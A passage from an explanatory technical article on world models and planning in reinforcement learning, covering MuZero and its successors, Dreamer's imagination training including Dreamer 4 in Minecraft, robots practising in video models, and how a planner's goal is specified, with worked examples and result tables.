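L = Σ [ℓ_r(u(t+k), r(k)) + ℓ_v(z(t+k), v(k)) + ℓ_p(π(t+k), p(k))] + c·‖θ‖²

with k running from 0 to 5. The three losses measure the errors in the reward, the value and the policy, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The targets are

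- u, the reward that the agent received
- π, the visit shares from the search at that step
- z, the final result in board games, or in Atari the rewards of the next ten steps plus the discounted value that a search estimated for the step after them.

The policy loss ℓ_p is the cross-entropy −Σ π(a)·log p(a). It is 0.99 for the cup example and would fall to 0.56 if the policy matched the visit shares exactly. The combined loss trains all three functions together, because the error in a value predicted five steps ahead depends on f, five applications of g, and h.

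A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each recorded game by searching old positions again with the latest networks. These searches provide fresh policy targets for 80 per cent of its training updates.

### The results of 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules and with a somewhat smaller network. DeepMind also tested it on 57 Atari video games, on a scale where random play scores 0 per cent and a human tester 100 per cent. MuZero's median score was 2,041 per cent, against 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, but it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards, and did worse than random play in *Skiing*.

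For each board game, DeepMind used 16 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to train MuZero and 1,000 more to play the training games. Play needed far more chips because the search ran 800 simulations for every move. Each Atari game took 8 TPUs for training and 32 for play, with 50 simulations per search, for 12 hours, or 480 TPU-hours in total. The agent played 20 billion frames, which would take more than ten years at normal speed. MuZero Reanalyze used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and reached a median score of 731 per cent, compared with 431 per cent for the best earlier agent with the same amount of data.

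### How much search does MuZero need?

DeepMind varied the amount of search MuZero used after training and found that the effect differed sharply between Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but it kept getting stronger as search time increased to 10 seconds. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the true rules, so errors in the learned model did no visible harm even in searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

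In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at about 100 and then fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this happened because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. The agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without looking ahead. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned most of what the search could add.

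Search mattered more during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the team replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, and kept the network the same size. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Another experiment varied the number of simulations per move in training and gave every agent 50 in the final test. With six simulations, the search could not try all eight of the game's possible actions, but the agent still learned an effective policy. Agents that trained with more simulations did considerably better.

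### Why MuZero is not a simple conversion

V-JEPA 2-AC began as a passive video model and was paired with a planner only after training, whereas MuZero's model is trained with its planner from the start. MuZero's search generates the games the model learns from, the policy targets, and part of the value targets.

Unlike an ordinary world model, the model can also learn latent states of any form that leads to good predictions of reward, value and policy. The loss doesn't compare a predicted latent state with the next image or its encoding. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the transition from one latent state to the next has no target of its own.

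The theory behind this approach is called value equivalence. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. A model is value-equivalent to the world for these sets if

E_model[r + γ·v(next state)] = E_world[r + γ·v(next state)]

for every policy and every function in them, where E is the average over what may happen next. If only the coaster earns a reward, a model may get the colour of the cup wrong and still pass this test, provided that no function in the set depends on colour. As the sets grow, fewer models pass, until only the true dynamics remain. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) studies a version that requires only the correct long-run value of each policy, and interprets MuZero's training loss in these terms.

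A value-equivalent model doesn't spend capacity on details like the grain of the wood, but it is tied to the reward it was trained on. If the same arm later had to sort cups by colour, a model trained only on the coaster task might have discarded the colour information it needed. With V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, a user can change the goal by supplying a new photograph. Another limitation is that MuZero can't be trained on ordinary internet video, which doesn't record actions or rewards.

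Tree search does not always require joint training. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language-model network with 2.7 billion parameters on written records of game positions. It learned to output the next position, the legal moves and the chance of winning after each one. After training, they placed it inside a tree search, with no game engine to check the moves. Its estimated chess rating rose from 2,923 without search to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. This is much closer to converting an existing model, but the training data contained move evaluations from Stockfish, a very strong chess program, so the network already had a good value function before search was added.

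### What the model learns

MuZero's loss encourages value equivalence but doesn't guarantee it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close the model comes. They trained 30 agents on *Cart Pole*, a pole-balancing task, 30 on *Lunar Lander* and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. For a given action sequence, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the discounted reward from the real game.

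When an agent followed its own usual policy, the model predicted short sequences almost perfectly. Its errors grew with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps covered in training. The team then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in *Cart Pole*, and of four in the other games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. Errors were larger for less likely sequences. In *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search will not settle on a better policy if the model's estimate of its value is too low.

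To test how well the model alone could support planning, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with random rollouts in the model. When they gave all actions equal priors instead of the learned ones, the search failed completely in *Lunar Lander* and *Breakout*. With the learned priors, it did better than the policy without search in *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, though by much less than the same search did in the true game. In *Breakout*, it could not beat the policy.

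Besides saving time, the priors keep the search close to actions that the agent often takes, where the model has been trained most. In *Cart Pole*, the team confirmed that the model's errors were smaller along paths explored with the learned priors than with equal ones. Without this constraint, a planner is more exposed to model exploitation, in which it picks actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

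The test was harsher than normal use, because MuZero ordinarily has a value function to shorten its rollouts. The complete agents played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. He et al. also cite an earlier study by Hamrick et al. in which planning after training did not significantly help in most domains, a result similar to DeepMind's own on Atari. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by letting the network represent policies and values better.

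In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the difference between board games and Atari. They trained a decoder to turn MuZero's latent states back into boards and screens. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps and blurred after about 20. The Atari predictions deteriorated sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Planning could make up for many of these errors, but very large search trees weakened play. DeepMind saw no such decline in Go, perhaps because it used far larger networks and trained them with 800 simulations per move instead of 16.

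### What the successors fixed

The 2019 version of MuZero needed a small set of possible actions, a deterministic environment, many simulations and a lot of experience. Later versions relaxed these requirements one by one.

A robot with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million possible actions, too many for each to have its own branch in a search tree. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of actions from the policy and searches only among those.

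The dynamics function predicts a single next state, so it cannot represent random outcomes such as the roll of a die. Stochastic MuZero splits each step into two parts, in which the action leads to an "afterstate" and a chance event leads from there to the next state. In the puzzle game *2048*, the afterstate is the board after the player slides the tiles, and the chance event is the appearance of a new tile.

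Gumbel MuZero deals with small search budgets. Two simulations cannot produce meaningful visit shares for eight actions, so training the policy on those shares may make it worse. According to *MiniZero* (2023), Gumbel MuZero adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the policy's unnormalized action scores and takes the k highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing k different actions from the policy. It then eliminates candidates in rounds. With four candidates and 16 simulations, each candidate would get two simulations, and the better two would then get four more each. The policy learns from the actions' estimated values instead of their visit counts. In theory, this guarantees that the search improves on the policy if the value estimates are right.

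The guarantee makes a practical difference. He and colleagues report that Gumbel MuZero learned to play Go well with two or four simulations per move. In *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), a combination of Gumbel and Stochastic MuZero learned with two simulations per move, while Stochastic MuZero alone could not.

EfficientZero (2021) reduced the amount of experience needed for training. Its main addition was a consistency loss, which trains each predicted latent state to resemble the encoding of the real next observation. This loss gives the dynamics function the target it lacked in MuZero, so the model is no longer purely value-equivalent. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous actions with a Gumbel search over sampled candidates. Some candidates come from the current policy and others from a flatter version of it, so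 the search also tries actions that are unlikely under the policy. For older data collected by an outdated policy, it computes the value target from a new search with the current model.

On a benchmark that allows only about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, the scores relative to human players were:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| DreamerV3 | 112% | 49% |
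| EfficientZero | 195% | 109% |
| BBF (no world model) | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 243% | 129% |

Across these games and 40 control tasks, EfficientZero V2 did better than DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, on 50 of 66 tasks. Its advantage shrank when the agents had more data. On the 20 control tasks with direct access to the robot's state, it averaged 723 points, slightly below the 741 of TD-MPC2, which combines MPPI with a learned value function. However, TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 latent states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts only 32.

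### Where tree search stands in 2026

ScaleZero, from *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), applies tree search with a shared world model to Atari games, simulated robots and text adventures. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces MuZero's single latent state with a set of vectors for separate objects. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares ways of improving a policy through search at different budgets, using chess and a small version of Go.

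The largest gains have come in controlling simulated humanoid robots. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained EfficientZero-Multitask (EZ-M), a single 16-million-parameter model, on up to 14 tasks at once. They argue that walking and climbing stairs require different actions but obey the same physics, so experience from one task improves the model for the others. With total experience held constant, performance rose as the number of tasks grew from one to four to nine. Training on the nine tasks took about 10 hours on two A40 graphics processors. The strongest competing method, BRC, has no world model and about a billion parameters, and it took over 40 hours on one A40. BRC remained better at tasks such as sitting, possibly because contacts between parts of the robot's body are hard to predict.

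EZ-M describes its policy for continuous actions as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) shows why this fits badly with tree search. The search picks a winner a from a handful of candidates, and training then adjusts the bell curve to make that winner more likely. For one dimension of the action, the derivative of the loss with respect to log σ is

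1 − ((a − μ) / σ)²

If the winner lies more than one spread from the mean, the gradient with respect to the spread is negative, so gradient descent widens the curve. This is usually what happens. For example, if value rises steadily in one direction, the best of eight samples lies on average about 1.4 spreads from the mean. The curve therefore tends to stay wide, which makes the robot's movements less precise.

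Iterative Gumbel Planning divides the range of each action dimension into 31 bins and learns a probability for each bin. The policy can then put all its weight on the best action the search finds without widening its distribution, though the bins introduce a small rounding error. At each decision, the method searches among eight candidate actions with 16 simulations, shifts the probabilities towards the best one, and searches again among that action and seven new candidates. This resembles a round of CEM, with a tree search in place of the scoring step.

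The following table gives results after a million simulator steps on seven difficult tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. They are averages of the best score that each training run reached, so they flatter all three methods somewhat:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | EZ-M | Iterative Gumbel Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, stand | 817 | 946 | 975 |
| Dog, walk | 720 | 915 | 959 |
| Dog, trot | 500 | 816 | 943 |
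| Dog, run | 229 | 406 | 613 |
| Humanoid, stand | 664 | 772 | 904 |
| Humanoid, walk | 628 | 779 | 912 |
| Humanoid, run | 190 | 259 | 369 |

Changing the policy accounts for much of the gain. A version with a Gaussian policy and the same two rounds of search scored 139 to 150 points lower on the three humanoid tasks. Four rounds of search were no better than two, and the method still scored below the best competing method at crawling, sitting and balancing.

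All these humanoid results come from simulators. Liu and colleagues warn that tree search may be too slow for a real robot that needs many decisions per second, and propose training a lightweight policy to imitate the planner.

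## How does an agent learn by practising inside its model?

Imagination training prepares a policy beforehand on rollouts of the world model, whereas model-predictive control and tree search plan at every decision. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* player learned this way, but the evolutionary algorithm that tuned it only compared the total scores of different controllers. Dreamer, a family of agents that reuses PlaNet's type of world model, also trains on imagined rollouts but estimates which actions within a rollout helped.

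### One round of practice

Suppose the robot arm has a store of recordings of itself pushing the cup around. A round of practice then has four steps:

1. Encode a recorded moment as a latent state.
2. Let the current policy choose a push, predict the reward and the next latent state, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
3. Estimate the value of every state in the rollout, and combine these estimates with the predicted rewards into a return for each step.
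4. Move the value function towards these returns. Make a push more likely if its return beat the value function's estimate, and less likely if it fell short.

The Dreamer papers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. As in PlaNet, the rollouts consist of latent states instead of images. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single graphics processor can therefore train on batches of about 16,000. The updates in step 4 don't change the world model's weights. If they did, training could raise the predicted return by making the model more optimistic instead of improving the policy.

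Like PETS and PlaNet, the first three versions of Dreamer repeatedly collect new experience and retrain the world model on it, and they alternate these steps with practice inside the model.

### The λ-return by hand

As in MuZero's search, a value estimate stands in for everything beyond the end of a rollout. Bringing in that estimate after one step relies heavily on the value function, which is poor early in training. Bringing it in only at the end relies on the world model being right at every step along the way. The λ-return is a weighted average over all the possible cut-off points. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, it is

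R(t) = r(t) + γ·[(1 − λ)·v(t+1) + λ·R(t+1)], with R(H) = v(H)

where r is the predicted reward, v the value estimate, γ the discount factor and H the horizon. With λ at 0, each return uses one reward and the next state's value. With λ at 1, it uses all the rewards in the rollout and only the last value.

Take a rollout of three pushes in which the third puts the cup on the coaster, so the predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Let the value function rate the four states, from the starting one to the last, at 2, 2, 3 and 4. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

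R(3) = 4
R(2) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) = 4.60
R(1) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4.60) = 3.42
R(0) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3.42) = 2.44

Taking a weighted average of the three cut-off points directly also gives 2.44. Stopping after one push gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 (weight 0.5), stopping after two gives 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 (weight 0.25), and using the whole rollout gives 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 4 = 3.73 (weight 0.25).

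Each return then serves two purposes:

| Push | Value estimate before the push | λ-return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.44 | +0.44 |
| Second | 2 | 3.42 | +1.42 |
| Third | 3 | 4.60 | +1.60 |

The value function learns to output the numbers in the third column. The advantage, which is the return minus the old estimate, trains the policy. All three pushes went better than expected, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat them. If another rollout from the same start shoved the cup off the table for a return of 0, that shove would have an advantage of −2 and become less likely. Written as a loss to minimize, with π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, this is

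L = −Σ advantage × log π(a|s) − η × entropy

The entropy term is largest when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. It stops the policy from settling too early on the first thing that works.

### Acting without search

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which uses a γ of 0.997, a λ of 0.95 and rollouts of 15 steps. With this γ and λ, the first push in the example would have a return of 4.72, because about 90 per cent of the weight falls on the example's whole rollout.

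In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from the policy without looking ahead. It uses the world model only to update the latent state with the newest observation. PlaNet, which has a closely related world model, predicts 120,000 latent states for every decision. However, a trained policy is tied to the rewards used in training. PlaNet could pursue a new objective at its next decision, whereas a Dreamer agent would have to practise again.

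### One set of settings for 150 tasks

Learning by trial and error usually requires engineers to retune settings such as the learning rate for every new kind of task, partly because rewards vary so much in size. With a learning rate suited to scores in the millions, an agent barely learns from a reward of 1. DreamerV3 predicts rewards and returns by assigning probabilities to bins whose spacing grows exponentially, so the same network can output 1 or 1,000,000. Before updating the policy, it also divides large returns by their usual range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This keeps the balance between reward and the policy's entropy, or randomness, similar across tasks.

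With these and several other stabilizing techniques, Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes. It beat PPO, which also used fixed settings, in all eight domains. On the 57 Atari games, it beat MuZero overall with much less computation, although MuZero scored higher in some games, such as *Ms. Pac-Man*.

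DreamerV3 learns its latent states by reconstructing what the agent observes and by predicting rewards and values. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked each of these signals in turn from shaping the latent states. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which uses no rewards, whereas MuZero relies on predicting rewards and values. If an agent can get most of its useful knowledge from observations alone, a passive recording is a much better starting point for conversion than MuZero's design would lead us to expect.

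DreamerV3 is best known for finding diamonds in *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player must first obtain a series of other items, including logs, planks, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe. The agent had no human recordings to copy, and received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, while PPO and two other standard methods never found one. Each run took about nine days on one A100 graphics processor.

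At the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. It also played a simplified game in which it received a list of its inventory, crafted items with single commands and broke blocks faster than a human player can. Mirror, the agent in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), played without the faster block breaking, single-command crafting or task rewards. After about 10 million steps, it made an iron pickaxe in 8.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.7 per cent for DreamerV3 at the same point. Neither had found a diamond by then.

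### Learning on real robots

A robot can learn its world model from its own actions in hours instead of weeks if the task is narrow enough. Wu and colleagues ran the second version of Dreamer on four physical robots, using the same settings on each and no simulators or demonstrations. One process trained the networks continuously while another controlled the robot, so the robot never had to stop for training.

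A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over within five minutes, stand up 20 minutes later and walk after about an hour. When the team began knocking it over with a pole, it took ten more minutes to learn to withstand light pushes or get back up quickly. Soft Actor-Critic, given the same time, learned only to roll over. The comparison rests on a single training run, and the reward was a carefully built sum of five terms for posture and speed.

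An industrial arm had a harder problem, because it saw the scene through a camera and got rewards only for grasping a ball (1 point) or dropping it in the opposite bin (10 points). It lost a point for dropping the ball in the same bin. The arm made little progress for two hours. After eight hours, it was moving 2.5 balls a minute, approaching the rate of a person with a joystick. PPO and Rainbow, another standard method, learned only to pick up balls and drop them back into the same bin.

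These results come from robots that could safely make uncontrolled movements for hours. A half-trained policy controlling a car, a large factory robot or hospital equipment could do serious damage, so in such cases an agent has to learn as much as possible from existing recordings.

### Dreamer 4: three phases of conversion

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game. The training data was 2,541 hours of play by people OpenAI had paid, with every key press and mouse movement recorded. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Unlike DreamerV3, the agent had to work from the screen image alone and craft items by moving the mouse through the game's menus.

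**Phase 1 trains the world model.** A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each frame into 256 tokens of 32 numbers each. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters then learns to predict the tokens of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Training used 256 to 1,024 Google TPU v5p chips.

The transformer is a diffusion model, so it starts each frame from random noise and turns it into a prediction over several passes. Typical diffusion models need 64 passes or more, which would make practice far too slow. A baseline with 64 passes produced 0.8 frames per second on one H100 graphics processor. Cutting it to four passes raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but made the videos much worse: their measured distance from real footage rose from 306 to 875.

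Training the network to cover the distance of two smaller steps in one large step brought the score back to 329 with four passes. The network also learned to predict the clean frame instead of the direction from noise to frame, which reduces the small errors that build up in long rollouts. After further changes to the training loss and the architecture, the model ran at 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game, with a score of 57.

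**Phase 2 gives the predictor a basic ability to act.** The team added extra tokens to the transformer that specify the current task, such as "mine iron ore", and attached two small networks, called heads, to those tokens' outputs. One head predicts the reward, and the other is a policy that learns by copying the recorded players' actions (behavioural cloning). The rewards came from the game's event logs, which record when a player mines or crafts something.

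Two precautions protect the world model during this phase. First, the task tokens can attend to the other tokens in the transformer, but no other tokens can attend to them. Otherwise the model might learn that a player with the task of mining iron usually finds it, and predict success whatever the agent does, a mistake similar to the one in the two-box example. Second, the video prediction trains only on an unselected sample of play, while the policy trains on sequences that led to success, because a world model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often.

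**Phase 3 is imagination training.** Rollouts start from recorded moments, the policy head chooses the actions, and the reward head and a new value head score the results with λ-returns. This phase updates only the policy and value heads. Training the whole transformer as well helped slightly but took more compute.

The policy loss differs from DreamerV3's:

L = (1 − α)·mean⁻[log π(a|s)] − α·mean⁺[log π(a|s)] + β·KL(π, π_prior)

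Here mean⁺ is the average over imagined steps with a zero or positive advantage, and mean⁻ is the average over steps with a negative one. With α = 0.5, the two groups count equally. The size of an advantage no longer matters, so the three pushes in the earlier table would all have the same weight, and a task with large rewards can't dominate training. The last term, with β = 0.3, penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the phase 2 policy. This keeps its behavior close to that of human players, and therefore close to situations in the world model's training data.

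### Which part of the conversion helped?

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, and reported how often it obtained each item, in per cent:

| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
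| Cloning from the world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Cloning from the world model gives Dreamer 4 before phase 3, so comparing the last two rows shows the effect of practice. Practice made no difference to gathering logs, which the agent could already do, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

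Even before any imagined practice, training the network as a world model raised cloning's success rate on the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent, a larger gain than practice added afterwards. Starting instead from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on far more images and text, gave 11.2 per cent. Predicting the game's video apparently taught the network things about *Minecraft* that general training did not.

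The agent found a diamond in only seven of 1,000 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. Most agents that made an iron pickaxe still failed to find a diamond. DreamerV3's 0.4 per cent is not directly comparable, because its episodes lasted at most 30 minutes and ended when the player died.

VPT, OpenAI's agent from 2022, copied players in 270,000 hours of YouTube video. The players' actions weren't recorded, so OpenAI trained a separate network on the paid recordings to infer them. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data and did far better, but some of this gap comes from its instructions rather than its world model. Dreamer 4 received a fixed list of 25 instructions during each episode, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds, while VPT had to decide for itself what to do next. Without such instructions, cloning from the world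 model produced an iron pickaxe in only 0.1 per cent of episodes, down from 16.9 per cent. It still made a stone pickaxe in 38.4 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for cloning from scratch and none for VPT.

The comparison also covers only the version of VPT that never played the game. After 194,000 hours of practice in the game, VPT did obtain diamonds and even diamond pickaxes.

To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. Only five were completed in Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* model, partly because Oasis would fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Such a model predicts what builders usually do next instead of what this player did, so a policy practising in it would learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall. Dreamer 4's model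 has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, though, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes change or become unclear.

By July 2026, a small team had published an open reproduction of the world model, according to Noqta's company blog post *OpenDreamer* (2026). It covered the tokenizer and transformer of phase 1, but not yet the cloning and practice that turn them into an agent.

### How many hours need action labels?

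Hafner and colleagues tested how much a world model can learn from video without recorded actions. They trained versions of Dreamer 4's model on all 2,541 hours of video while hiding most of the actions. Where an action was missing, the transformer received a learned placeholder.

They then gave each model the actions from unseen recordings and compared its predictions with the real video over the next 16 frames. On their scale, 0 per cent is the accuracy of a model trained without actions and 100 per cent is that of a model trained with all of them. With ten labelled hours, the model reached 53 per cent on PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and 75 per cent on SSIM, which compares their local structure. A hundred hours, or 4 per cent of the data, raised these figures to 85 and 100 per cent. The labelled hours were the first in the data set, so they covered fewer players and worlds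 than a random selection would have.

A second experiment tested whether what a model learns about the effects of actions carries over to unfamiliar places. *Minecraft* has two regions that look very different from its ordinary landscape: the Nether, full of lava and red rock, and the End, with its yellow blocks and black towers. A model trained on video of all three, but with actions only from the ordinary landscape, reached 76 per cent by PSNR and 80 per cent by SSIM in the other two. The model needed the unlabelled video, since in an earlier trial a model trained without any footage of the Nether predicted it poorly.

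V-JEPA 2-AC learned a robot's actions from under 62 hours of clips. This result and the *Minecraft* test both suggest that a strong video model needs tens to hundreds of hours of labelled actions, rather than many thousands. However, the *Minecraft* test is limited as evidence about agents. It covered sixteen frames, which is less than a second of play, and measured image quality instead of success at a task. The policy in phase 2 also learns from recorded actions, and the agent that found diamonds had recorded actions for its entire data set.

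### Robots that practise in video models

In Dreamer 4's robot experiment, the team trained a world model on 180 hours of robot recordings but did not train a policy inside it. People could steer an imagined arm in the model to pick up objects or flip a bowl. Hafner has since left Google DeepMind to run Embo, a company developing AI for general-purpose robots.

In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved a real two-armed robot through practice inside a video model. They started with a model that took text instructions, added an action input and trained it on large collections of robot data, then on recordings of each task. They chose this model for its speed. It generates 25 steps of video from several cameras in under two seconds, while Cosmos takes more than ten minutes.

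RISE does not try to imagine a task to its end. Its policy proposes a short sequence of movements, the model predicts the H frames that would follow, and a separate network V estimates how close each frame is to success. The score of the sequence is

A = (1/H) Σ V(predicted frame k) − V(current frame)

If the current frame is rated 0.40 and the predicted frames average 0.46, the movements score the difference, 0.06. The policy takes this score as an extra input and learns which movements go with which score, so it can learn from failures too. On the real robot, it always receives the highest score and produces the movements that go with it. Because errors accumulate in generated video, each rollout covers at most two such sequences of movements.

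The base policy was π0.5, and RECAP is a method that learns from the same recordings with similar scores but without imagined practice. Success rates on the real robot were:

| Task | π0.5 | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Pack a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Close a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

The comparison with RECAP is more informative because it estimates the benefit of imagination, at 35 to 45 percentage points. In separate brick-sorting tests, the policy also needed real recordings. It completed 5 per cent of trials when these made up 10 per cent of its training data, 50 per cent when they made up 60 per cent, and only 30 per cent when they made up 90 per cent. The robot does not use the world model after training, so it acts as fast as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces robot time with a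 lot of computing, and that the model still predicts impossible events in rare situations.

A fixed world model becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because the new policy visits states that the recordings did not cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes one remedy, World-VLA-Loop, which adds the updated policy's rollouts to the model's training. DreamerV3 gets this correction automatically by playing the real game. Dreamer 4 doesn't have it and relies on the penalty that keeps its policy close to human play.

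An agent can practise inside its world model without aiming at a reward. In *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a robot agent practises imitating expert demonstrations there. Ordinary cloning shows a policy only the states that the expert reached, so the policy never learns to recover from its own mistakes. A policy that practises in a model makes those mistakes during training. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must carry out five instructions in a row, the agent completed an average of 1.30 in an environment it had never seen, compared with 0.67 for a cloned policy.

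Practice can also preserve old skills. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), robots use imagined rollouts both to learn new tasks and to rehearse earlier ones. Rehearsal is less demanding of the world model. A2World, one of the paper's world models, often failed to generate successful rollouts of an unfamiliar task, but its rollouts were still good enough for rehearsal, where the policy only has to keep doing what it already does.

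## What must the planner be given to aim at?

The planners described so far took their objectives from photographs (V-JEPA 2-AC) or from rewards defined by a game or an engineer (MuZero and Dreamer). Engineers also use learned value functions and instructions in words. These four kinds of objective need different data, and each leaves something out.

### A picture of the goal

V-JEPA 2-AC minimizes the latent distance to a photograph of the desired result. This objective takes the least work to set up, because it needs no labels or further training, but someone has to bring about the result before photographing it. The photograph also specifies irrelevant details, such as where the arm ends up. It can't express a choice ("any of the three coasters") or a condition to meet along the way ("without touching the laptop").

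It also cannot specify anything that the encoder leaves out. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a simulated task in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel's design succeeded in 98 per cent of trials on Push-T but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. Actions change so little of the picture in SLIM that the encoder could predict well without recording where the disc and the objects were, so almost every action sequence had the same cost. The team added a training loss that required a small network to work out the action from two consecutive latent states. The positions reappeared in the latent states, and success rose to 35 per cent.

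*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that latent distance can be misleading even when the predictor is perfect. Suppose the current latent state is (0, 0), goal A is (1, 0) and goal B is (0, 2), so A is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate of every latent state by ten puts A at a distance of 10 and leaves B at 2. The predictions stay exactly as accurate if the predictor undoes this scaling before each prediction and reapplies it afterwards. Training on prediction alone therefore doesn't favor either version.

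### Two places on either side of a wall

Take an agent that moves one square at a time on a grid. It stands in column 3, row 1, and its goal is in column 5, row 1. A wall fills column 4 except for a door in row 5. The pictures of the two places differ only in the position of a dot, so suppose that the latent distance between them is simply the straight-line distance. The shortest route goes up to the door, through it and back down:

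| Moves made | Position (column, row) | Straight-line distance | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | (3, 5) | 4.5 | 6 |
| 6 | (5, 5) | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | (5, 3) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9 | (5, 2) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | (5, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A planner that minimizes the distance to the goal at the end of its rollout must look nine moves ahead to find a plan that beats standing still. With a shorter horizon, it stays at the wall no matter how many sequences it samples. If it instead minimized the number of steps left to the goal, looking one move ahead would be enough.

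Sommer and Schilling tested this in TwoRoom, a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway, using CEM with a horizon of 25 steps. With LeWorldModel's latent distance, the agent reached 84.0 per cent of goals 25 steps away and 13.3 per cent of those 100 steps away. With the same world model and search, a learned estimate of the steps to the goal raised these figures to 100 and 73.0 per cent. The learned estimate did not improve success at 100 steps with a second world model, PLDM, which reached 52.0 per cent of goals with latent distance and 49.3 per cent with the learned estimate.

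The number of steps between two states can also depend on the direction. An arm can knock a cup off the table with one push, but no number of pushes will bring it back. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this exactly. Some newer methods therefore use a quasi-distance, which can be different in each direction.

### Learning the number of steps

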